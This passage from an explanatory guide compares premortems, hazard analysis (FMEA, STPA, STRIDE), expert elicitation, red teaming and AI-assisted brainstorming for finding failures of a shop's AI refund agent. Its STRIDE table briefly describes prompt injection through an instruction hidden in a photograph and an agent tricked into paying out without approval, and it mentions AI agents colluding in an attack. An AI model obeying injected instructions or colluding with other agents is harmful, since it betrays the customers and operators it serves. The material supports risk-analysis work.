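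The backcasting team also found the overnight update, by negating the condition that the agent has a current record. A premortem might find it if someone from the telephone desk attends. The advantage of STPA is that the team asks the same questions about every command, including ones nobody worries about. For example, asking what happens if the agent closes a complaint too early may reveal as much as spending another hour on refunds.

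There isn't much evidence that STPA finds more in practice. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students used FMEA, STPA and fault trees to analyse the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA led to a wider range of safety requirements, but it took inexperienced people longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use.

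The experiment counted the different requirements the students wrote, but nobody compared those requirements with accidents that had happened. Experiments that count the reasons in a premortem have the same weakness. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to one system, which warns a driver of a collision and then brakes, and concluded that the two methods gave similar results. The findings may not conflict, because Sulaman and colleagues compared the content of two analyses, while the student experiment compared counts. The main reason to choose STPA for an AI agent is still the argument that it covers interactions between parts that work as intended.

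### STRIDE: what an attacker could do

STRIDE, a threat-modelling method from Microsoft, takes its name from the initials of six types of threat. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, describe how it works. The team draws a diagram of how data moves between users, programs and stores of data, and writes down its assumptions about security. A table then shows which types of threat apply to each kind of element. A user outside the system, for instance, is open to only two of them, spoofing and repudiation. A running program is open to all six, so the row for the refund agent is full. Turned on its side, it might look like this:

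| Type of threat | Meaning | Threat to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another user or program | A man gives an old order number and writes as his former wife |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | A customer hides an instruction in a photograph, and the agent follows it as if it were one of the shop's rules |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | A customer says that no refund arrived, and the log can't settle the matter |
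| Information disclosure | Obtaining private information | The agent tells one customer another's address |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Someone sends 50,000 false complaints, and real ones wait for days |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining access that the system should refuse | A customer gets the agent to pay $900 without an employee's approval |

For each type, the team consults a catalogue of more specific threats and decides which apply under its assumptions. Vu's future-back method, by contrast, starts from an imagined loss.

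A premortem would probably turn up some of these threats. The shop's team had already thought of the former husband and the useless log. Support staff who have never dealt with an attack are less likely to think of hidden instructions or floods of false complaints. But nothing in the table would lead anyone to the swollen battery, because that customer sends an honest message. A company that does only threat modelling may protect its agent well against criminals but still miss failures that happen in ordinary use.

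### Different teams, different lists

The failures a hazard analysis finds depend on the team as well as the description it works from. The two hospital groups that did an FMEA of the same two antibiotics agreed on the main steps, from starting treatment to stopping it, but each group identified 50 failures and only 17 were on both lists. Their scores also differed markedly, so the hospitals would have had different priorities.

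The formula for estimating what two groups have missed gives a total of 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 failures, from those figures. Each group would have found about a third of them, and together they found 83. The estimate is rough, and the groups shared at least one blind spot, since neither listed omitted doses.

Incident reports give a different figure. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared the groups' work with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Thirteen of them (59%) were of a type the groups had foreseen, though 22 incidents are too few for a precise estimate. The groups also expected worse consequences than the reports described. Staff classed every incident as causing minor harm or none, while the groups gave most of the corresponding failures a severity between 5 and 7. This may be because people who imagine a failure think of its worst outcome, or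 because staff report only some of what goes wrong.

These results suggest that premortems and hazard analysis differ less than they appear to. People can use the description to decide where to look, but they still have to imagine what could go wrong there.

STRIDE gives people more help because its catalogue lists the threats for them. Scandariato and colleagues measured how well that works with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers, and two security experts reviewed their reports.

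| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Average elements in the diagram | 14 | 47 |
| Average precision | 81% | 76% |
| Average recall | 36% | 31% |
| Average person-hours per team | 25 | 74 |

Most of the threats the students listed were real, but the students missed nearly two-thirds of those that applied. They had the catalogue in front of them, so poor imagination can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had the impression that the number of possible threats overwhelmed the teams. The best team found 53 of 55 threats, and the weakest found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more hours didn't find more threats, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

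The true recall may be lower. A threat counted as missed only if it was in STRIDE's own catalogue, so dangers outside the catalogue could not reduce the score. EFCOG's 74% for premortems at Savannah River has a similar flaw. The STRIDE figure is more informative because the experts determined which threats applied without relying on the teams' findings.

Neither figure shows whether STRIDE would find more than a premortem, and the study had no group that worked without it. It does allow a small comparison, because in the third year the four teams wrote security requirements for login and data access both before and after using STRIDE. Before the analysis, every team neglected login, although the instructions asked for it, and assumed that the system would know who its users were. Afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious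 login attempts. They also realised that customers need a way to check that they are dealing with the real system.

Some of the improvement may have come from attempting the same task a second time. Another drawback is that some of the later requirements focused on technical detail rather than the information that needed protection. Still, "the system knows who its users are" is the kind of assumption that people in a premortem might share without noticing.

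How analysts work through the diagram may matter less. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared students who examined each element with students who examined each interaction between elements. Results from 45 students showed no significant difference in precision or in correct threats found per hour. The study also could not show that the variants are equivalent, so a modest difference is still possible.

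The point at which a team considers how serious a threat is may matter more. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared a technique in which people assess risk first with one in which they assess it last. The risk-first group found twice as many high-priority threats and worked out detailed attacks, while the other group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. A premortem also starts with a serious failure, so the result gives some indirect support for holding one before a long analysis of a diagram. However, the study found no difference in productivity, and its participants were looking only for attacks.

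### Where does the model go?

Hazard analysis works better on a refund system than on the language model inside it, because engineers can divide the system into functions, commands and data flows, but nobody can identify the part of the model that handles politeness or arithmetic.

Rismani and colleagues heard this objection when they interviewed 30 people at six companies in 2022. The participants assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems for work, and only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then described how they might apply the methods to a system they had assessed.

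Most of them welcomed the structure. Some said the steps of FMEA resembled their existing exercises for imagining a product's best and worst outcomes. They had no trouble naming failure modes but doubted that they could name all of them. Scoring seemed harder, because they couldn't tell whether a serious concern was 10% or 90% likely. They also noticed that FMEA doesn't make a team think about how people and the system affect each other.

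STPA appealed to participants because it starts with the people who could be harmed and what they could lose. But it was unfamiliar and would require more cooperation between departments, and participants wanted evidence that it worked before they invested in it. A product manager thought both methods were so far from the culture of software engineering that companies would need to hire a new kind of employee. Participants also wondered how anyone could apply either method to a general-purpose model, which has no single use to analyse.

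These are first impressions from people who had just heard of the methods, and nobody in the study carried out an analysis. They are useful mainly as a list of obstacles. Some also apply to premortems, such as managers rewarding product teams only for launching. A premortem avoids others because it needs no scores, no diagram and hardly any training.

One way around the problem of the model is to treat it as a single step in a longer process. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, propose this for hospitals that use AI to read scans. They trained a model to outline the liver in CT images, and it did well on ordinary tests. When they made a change to an image that a person would hardly notice, the outline became clearly worse. A hospital can't list every such image, but it can map the steps before and after the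 model, use FMEA to work out what a bad outline would lead to, and use a fault tree to trace how a harmful result could occur. Mercolli and colleagues argue that the workflow often causes bad results, even when the equipment works.

A team can treat the refund agent the same way. It writes "the model misreads the message" as one failure mode, without trying to list the misreadings, and asks who would notice before the refund is paid. But this one line may hide a hundred different failures, including the empty box and the swollen battery. Mercolli and colleagues use a generic example, which shows how a hospital could do the analysis but not how many failures it would catch. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues for using STPA on the most capable AI systems.

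### Before the parts are fixed

Bettin and colleagues used a premortem on their tablet service partly because they did not yet know its components early in the design. An FMEA could in principle produce a thorough catalogue of what might go wrong with each component, but only once the components were known. They add that FMEA has no straightforward way to include events outside the system, such as a library closing for a month.

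Suppose the shop hasn't decided whether its agent will pay refunds or only recommend them to an employee. An FMEA of the payment function could take days, and the shop might never build that function. The premortem prompt "we launched a refund agent and had to withdraw it" works for either design and may help the shop choose between them. If most of the reasons the team gives for the withdrawal involve money going to the wrong person, the team has an argument for having the agent only recommend refunds.

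Teams can also use other methods at this stage. Wang and Wagner (2018) agree that FMEA and fault trees need a detailed and stable design, but argue that STPA can start from a rough design and guide the rest of it. For STPA, the shop could draw the agent, the employee and the customer as three boxes and ask which commands pass between them. STRIDE also needs only a first sketch of the system, and some engineers use FMEA early by applying it to broad functions instead of components. A premortem can start sooner than any of these, when the team has a purpose and a plan but hasn't yet worked out the parts of the system.

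It makes sense to hold the premortem first, even when a diagram exists, so that the diagram doesn't steer people's answers. The team can then try to place each reason for failure on the diagram. If a reason doesn't fit anywhere, as with the telephone staff's separate program, either the diagram is incomplete or the failure lies in the organisation around the system. Hazard analysis then covers the parts that nobody mentioned. Bettin and colleagues say that for dangerous systems, a premortem can accompany more deliberate methods but can't replace them.

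Those methods take a lot of time, which explains why teams are tempted to skip them. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) tells hospital teams to plan 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a first FMEA on a narrow topic. With six people, that is 60 to 90 hours of work, compared with about nine for the Michigan team's two premortems. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 topics, completed analyses of eight, and dropped seven because the participants had no time.

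The table compares five methods. No study has compared all five, so what it lists each method as tending to find and miss is mostly inferred from how the method works. Even for threat modelling, which is standard advice in software security, *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) notes that few studies have looked at how organisations apply it.

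| Method | What the team needs | Time | Tends to find | Tends to miss | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | A plan and people who know different parts of it | From half an hour to three hours | Awkward truths, organisational problems, outside events | Dull parts, assumptions that everyone shares | Several experiments, one of which checked lists against a real project's surprises |
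| Backcasting with negated conditions | A precise description of success | Probably longer than a short premortem | Missing rules and roles, steps in the wrong order | Harms unrelated to the stated goal | Experiments on planning, but not on finding failure modes |
| FMEA | A list of functions or parts | 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a first, narrow topic | Failures of single parts or steps | Combinations of causes, outside events | Hospital studies found little agreement between teams and unsound scores |
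| STPA | At least a rough diagram of commands and feedback | Longer than FMEA for beginners | Unsafe interactions between parts that work | Commands and people missing from the diagram | A small student experiment favoured it, and a case study found results similar to FMEA's |
| STRIDE | A diagram of data flows and a list of security assumptions | About 25 person-hours for a small system and 74 for a larger one | Known types of attack | Harm without an attacker, threats outside the catalogue | Student teams had high precision and low recall |

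## What can outside experts, red teams and language models add?

Nobody at the shop has ever investigated a battery fire, so an outside expert can supply knowledge the team wouldn't get from more silent writing. A red team attacks or misuses a working system to find its failures, so it can replace a guess with an observation. A language model can produce another list of possible failures in minutes, without the fear of a manager that might keep an employee quiet. Each of the three also introduces its own errors.

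### Turning worries into probabilities

A premortem gives a team possible reasons for failure but not their probabilities, and the team can't get those by voting on the cards. Expert panels can estimate the probabilities if someone asks them a precise question.

The best-known procedure is Delphi, which consists of repeated anonymous rounds of expert judgement with feedback between rounds:

1. An organiser chooses the experts and writes the questions.
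2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
4. The experts read it and keep or change their answers.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, or when the answers stop moving, the organiser combines them.

Because the experts are anonymous, a junior expert can contradict a famous one without either knowing it. But an expert who doesn't understand a colleague's reason can't simply ask what it meant.

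Delphi studies usually aim for consensus, but *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a variant called Policy Delphi to map disagreements about how Europe should govern AI. In the study, 29 experts rated how desirable and how probable various policies were. Some of the most desirable policies, such as a larger role for citizens, seemed less likely to happen. A backcasting team could ask experts to rate its own conditions in the same two ways. If the refund agent badly needs a condition that the experts think is unlikely to hold, the team should negate that condition first.

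The IDEA protocol lets the experts talk to each other. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the four steps to AI:

- **Investigate:** each expert studies the same material and makes a first estimate alone, with a written reason.
- **Discuss:** the organiser shows the group a summary, and the experts question each other's reasons.
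- **Estimate:** each expert makes a second estimate alone.
- **Aggregate:** the organiser combines the second estimates by a formula.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that experts should use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and that they don't have to agree at the end. The choice of formula for combining their estimates is therefore important.

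### Why the pooling rule matters

Suppose four experts estimate the chance that the refund agent will contribute to an injury in its first year, and their answers are 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The mean is 11.75%, and the median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 7.5%. If the shop has decided to delay the launch if the combined estimate is 10% or higher, it will delay if it uses the mean but not if it uses the median.

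The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest answer is. If the fourth expert had said 90%, the median would still be 7.5%, while the mean would rise to 26.75%. Using the median is useful if she misread the question, but dangerous if she is the only one of the four who has worked with batteries. The shop should decide how to combine the answers before it sees them, and then find out why one of them is so different.

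In a pilot study by Murray and colleagues, cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in making and deploying malicious software with help from a language model. The researchers told them to assume a 25% chance without the model. They then showed the experts five problems from Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking problems, and asked them to treat each as the hardest one that the model could solve. For each problem, the experts had seven and a half minutes to make an estimate alone, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

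On the easiest exercise, six experts first estimated between 25% and 35%, and the seventh estimated 75%. The mean was 35% and the median 28%. After the discussion, the seventh expert lowered their estimate to 30%, and the mean and median were both about 28%. The researchers report that some experts had understood the question differently, particularly on the early exercises, which may explain the 75% estimate.

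Discussion did not always bring people together. The experts worked in two groups, and for the fourth exercise the raw data contain these estimates:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

The estimates within each group moved closer together, while the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. The mean of all five final answers is 48%, although nobody's estimate lay between 33% and 55%. The median is 55%, largely because Group A had one more member.

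The reasons are more useful than either number. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real attacks involve many messy, connected problems, and that solving isolated exercises helps little. With only five people, this difference could be due to how they were grouped. But a team that received only "48%" would not have learned that the estimate depends on how much an exercise can show about a real attack. If the groups had exchanged written reasons before their final estimates, as in a Delphi study, this question might have come up sooner.

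### What 272 experts concluded about AI risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger Delphi for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. The experts worked from a fixed list of 24 kinds of AI risk and, for most questions, rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Between rounds, they saw how others had answered and why.

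The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments took no additional precautions against AI risks. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both fell to 12%.

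These figures are means, and the panel disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. A mean of 21.5% could come from a panel in which everyone gives roughly that figure, or from one in which three-quarters say 5% and the rest say 71%. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

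Readers also cannot combine the 18 risks into one overall probability, because the survey had no questions about how the risks were connected. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%. If they all depended on the same event, it would be 10%. A team that assigns a probability to each card from its premortem will have the same problem.

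For a team building one system, the list may be more useful than the probabilities. It includes "multi-agent risks", such as collusion between AI systems. The experts were rating that category months before hundreds of agents cooperated in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A team that had gone through the 24 categories would have had a reason to ask whether its agents could communicate. But the category is much too broad to count as a prediction, and a panel that only rates a fixed list can't find failure modes missing from it.

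The ranking also depends on the question asked. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth when specialists rated severity. For the shop, this category includes staff who approve large refunds without reading the case. The team would be wrong to drop that card because a panel considering global risks ranked overreliance near the bottom.

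### Spending the experts' time on one number

Expert panels are hard to recruit and slow to run. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts for an IDEA study, and nine agreed. A single attack scenario could require 50 estimates from each person, with ranges and reasons, before the second round began. The researchers say the process takes weeks or months. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that few people know both a field of risk and how developers build AI systems.

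A small team can reduce the work by breaking a risk into factors, as the cybersecurity study did with the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. For the swollen battery, the shop might reason like this:

> 200 reports of dangerous products a year × 5% that never reach an employee × 2% that then lead to an injury = 0.2 injuries a year

That is one injury every five years. The shop can count the reports in its old messages and estimate the 5% with a test. Only the 2% needs a battery expert. If the experts' answers range from 0.5% to 8%, the result ranges from 0.05 to 0.8 injuries a year, and the shop knows which number to research further. Someone who had to guess the risk of injury in one step would have combined these estimates without seeing which one was so uncertain.

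In the cybersecurity study, each of the nine experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. The confidence question is easy to skip but should be kept, because two people can both answer "between 1% and 5%" when one is almost certain of that range and the other thinks it is only 50% likely to be right. The experts in this study differed greatly in how confident they were.

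### Failures somebody has seen

Red teams and incident records provide evidence that a premortem lacks. If a tester gets the agent to reveal a customer's address, the team doesn't need to debate whether that could happen.

A test that finds nothing is harder to learn from. Suppose the shop sends the agent 40 reports of dangerous products and every one reaches an employee. If the true failure rate were 7%, the agent would still pass all 40 about one time in twenty (0.93<sup>40</sup> ≈ 5%). With 200 real reports a year, that rate would leave about 14 unread. This calculation also assumes that the test messages resemble real ones.

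Random tests are more likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 500 messages has a 55% chance of not appearing in 300 random tests, but it would occur about 100 times in 50,000 customer messages. A red team can do better than random testing because its members look for weak points and build on what nearly worked. Their results are good evidence that a failure can happen, but because they search for failures this way, their success rate is poor evidence of how often the shop's ordinary customers will encounter one.

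A red team's findings also depend on its instructions. If the shop asks the team to make the agent pay out money, the team may find ten kinds of fraud and never report a hot battery. Outsiders can rarely check how serious such gaps are. According to *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, a recent review found that non-disclosure agreements generally hide how companies do their red teaming, and some researchers have called the practice "security theatre". The shop can at least require its own red team to record what it tried, how often, and what it left out.

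People who see the same test failure can still disagree about what it means outside the test, as the two groups in the malware pilot did. Suppose a tester obtains an address after 60 increasingly devious messages. The engineer may say that no customer would try that hard. The head of support, who remembers the former husband, may say that he would send far more.

A red team needs a working system and somewhere safe to attack it, and the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a test can harm other companies. Teams can consult incident records before anyone has written any code, and these records can make an unfamiliar risk easier to discuss. In the brainstorming workshops described below, people could call up reports of real harm, such as romance fraud involving relationship chatbots, and one participant said these reports were especially useful.

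Incident records cover only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and those involving AI go out of date quickly. The larger study by Murray and colleagues based its estimates of cyberattacks without AI on statistics that were often two or three years old, from before attackers used AI widely. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench exercises in May 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the later model that the researchers used as their reference, solved 55%. A team should therefore read old incidents mainly for problems in the system around the model, such as a program that had access to the wrong accounts, because those lessons still apply when the model changes.

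### Ten workshops with an AI assistant

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* reports the most detailed test of a language model in a risk session, based on workshops held in 2025. The researchers first designed an AI assistant in five workshops with 28 people, then ran ten more with 54 people, some with the assistant and some without. Six of the ten dealt with a chatbot companion for emotional support and four with a system for allocating donated kidneys. Teams listed possible benefits and risks, grouped them and proposed mitigations.

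Most teams used one of two structured methods. In the Futures Wheel, people write down what would happen if the AI system became common, then what those consequences would lead to. In Empathy Mapping, they describe what one affected person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. Some teams in the chatbot workshops brainstormed without a structured method.

| Ideas listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
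|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

The assisted teams listed 48% more ideas about the chatbot. For the kidney system, the paper's text gives the increase as 22%, but its counts work out to 41%. Both totals overstate how much the assistant helped teams find failure modes, because they include mitigations as well as risks. The number of risks listed rose by only 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system, and 30 of the 40 extra ideas about the kidney system were mitigations. On these figures, the assistant was better at suggesting mitigations than at finding risks.

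Five people rated each idea. For the chatbot, they rated the assisted teams' risks as more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5), more probable and more severe, but no more original. For the kidney system, the assisted teams' risks scored higher only on how specific they were to that system. The raters were frequent AI users from an online pool who worked in law or AI engineering. They could probably judge a chatbot's risks, but those backgrounds don't qualify them to notice when a team has missed a risk that would be obvious to a transplant surgeon.

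The ten workshops covered two subjects, one with three methods and the other with two, and each combination was run once with AI and once without. A single talkative team could therefore account for much of a difference. The researchers say that fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the assistant. If that share held for the chatbot, the assistant wrote at most about 60 of the 242 ideas, fewer than the surplus of 79. Either its hints led people to further ideas of their own, or the assisted teams would have written more anyway.

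The researchers also noticed that the risks people thought of themselves were more often about whole systems and long periods, while the assistant's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. An assistant that only adds more risks about the model's abilities won't help a team find failures like the unread refund report.

### When to bring the model in

An early version of the assistant added ideas every five to seven minutes. People found this intrusive, and one called it patronising. Reading the long suggestions also interrupted the conversation. The final version contributed only when asked, kept its text short and, in the early stage, gave hints instead of finished ideas.

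Teams mostly used the language model when they had run out of ideas or were short of time. Several wanted to collect their own ideas first. They were happy to let it sort the notes into groups, a job nobody enjoyed. But one participant said that people became "less critical" of its suggestions under time pressure.

The paper concludes that an assistant works better when people call on it than when it interrupts them. That is plausible, but the ten workshops did not compare the two. Only the design workshops, which had different participants, used the interrupting version, so the evidence on timing is what participants said and when they chose to ask for help. In a proper test, every team would get the same suggestions, but some teams would get them before the silent writing and others after it. The test would then count the different failure modes each team ended up with.

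In the chatbot workshops, people with the assistant also finished more confident that they could assess the risks (3.80 against 3.03 out of 5), less anxious and more willing to recommend the chatbot companion. The paper treats these effects as benefits, but in a premortem they could be a warning sign. Jørgensen's developers also became more optimistic after spending more effort on risks, and the workshops provided no evidence that the chatbot companion had become any safer.

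### Models in place of people

A model that can help a team might also replace the experts or the team itself. The larger cybersecurity study tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could replace the experts by giving it descriptions of five invented experts and asking for estimates from each point of view. The model's probability estimates were close to those of the nine real experts, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, were often much lower. The gap between the model's and the experts' estimates of total risk grew as the assumed AI system became more capable. The simulated experts were also less uncertain than the real ones.

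Nobody yet knows the true numbers, so agreement with experts doesn't show that an estimate is accurate, and the lower estimates could turn out to be better. The small uncertainty is more worrying, because five answers from one model given five descriptions all come from the same training. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between five people with separate careers. The researchers found that pooling the answers and running a second round did not significantly change the quality of the estimates.

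*Scalable Delphi* (2026) goes further and has language models act as both the experts and the mediator. It notes that someone can repeat the whole procedure after changing one input, which no human panel would put up with. The shop could run it with a refund limit of $200 and again with $500 to see which estimates change. This would show what the model's answers depend on, but not whether they are right. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* had similar doubts about simulated experts because the approach is new and lacks validation, but they were keen to see it tested because real experts are scarce.

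Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, make the most direct comparison of failure lists. Their qualitative case study, which they describe as an initial step, compares students' premortem reasons with GPT-4's evaluation of the same plan. Similar lists would be only weak evidence that the model is as good as the students, because both may have given the reasons that anyone would.

To measure recall and precision, researchers need a project whose real failures they know, as in the torpedo experiment. A language model may have read the project's history during training, so to test one, researchers would have to use unpublished failures or build a system with hidden faults. They should also count the failures that only the model finds, because a mediocre list that includes failures the team missed is more useful than an excellent list that repeats the team's own.

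### Klein on what a team would lose

Klein addressed the question in *Can AI do pre-mortems for us?*, an April 2025 essay in *Psychology Today*. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The Pre-Mortem Technique*, he conceded that language models write good lists of risks in minutes, while a team needs an hour or more. But he argued that if a model did the premortem, junior members would miss a safe occasion to criticise the plan, the leader would not learn who notices which risks, and the team would not build the shared understanding that helps when trouble comes.

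The first of these claims is the most convincing. Career risk doesn't make a model's answers less candid, but the model also lacks the awkward facts. Unless somebody types in that the head of support opposes the project, the model's output can include that only as a guess. The person who knows still has to decide whether to tell, and typing it into another company's software creates another record that a lawyer could find.

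The second benefit conflicts with anonymity, which protects the first. If a facilitator shuffles unsigned cards, the manager can't see that only the newest engineer thought of the payment log. A team of six has to choose how much of each benefit it wants. If people fear the manager, anonymity seems better, because a manager learns little about people who write down only safe reasons.

Evidence for the third benefit is thin. McDermott has forgotten what her first project with Klein was about, but she remembers that the premortem brought the team together. This is one admirer's memory after twenty years. The AI-assisted workshops can't confirm or rule out the benefit, because they recruited individuals instead of existing teams, kept people in the room and didn't measure whether anyone later spoke up or coordinated better. Participants did want to think first and ask the assistant later, which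 fits Klein's view that working out the reasons is valuable in itself.

For a fairer test, researchers could assign real teams to read a language model's list of possible failures, hold an ordinary premortem, or hold a premortem and then read the list. A month later, they could ask each person what worried their colleagues, and add a deliberate flaw to the plan to see who objects. If the teams that only read the list did as well as those that held a premortem, Klein would be wrong about the social benefits of premortems.

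### A possible sequence

The following order is a proposal reasoned from this evidence. It is untested as a whole.

1. The team holds its premortem and negates its backcasting conditions before it consults anyone else. Each card carries a mark for its source.
2. People read three or four incident reports, chosen for what went wrong around the model, and write alone for another five minutes.
3. Someone gives a language model a description of the system and the list, and asks which parts no card mentions. The team judges the answers while it still has time to reject them.
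4. The team picks out the cards that nobody present can assess and takes each to an outsider. The shop might call a battery engineer and someone who has investigated refund fraud.
5. Once the agent works in a closed environment, testers try to produce each listed failure. A red team that has not seen the list attacks the agent separately.
6. Experts estimate probabilities only where tests can't settle the question and the answer could change the launch.
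7. Three months after launch, the team compares complaints and incidents with the list, and counts which source had found each real failure.

People list failures before the model does because anyone who has read 30 polished suggestions can no longer think of their own without being influenced. The model's list takes only minutes and is just as useful if made later. Hazard analysis fits after the fourth step, when the design is firm enough to draw. Keeping the list from the red team is somewhat less efficient, but it lets the shop compare two separate lists, at least for the kind of failure that attackers find.

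A team short of time can drop the sixth step first, since finding a fix matters more than assigning a percentage for most cards. The seventh step is worth keeping because it takes little time and shows which sources are useful. If 30 cards from the model led the shop to one real failure and six from the support desk led it to four, the shop will know to invite the support desk next time.
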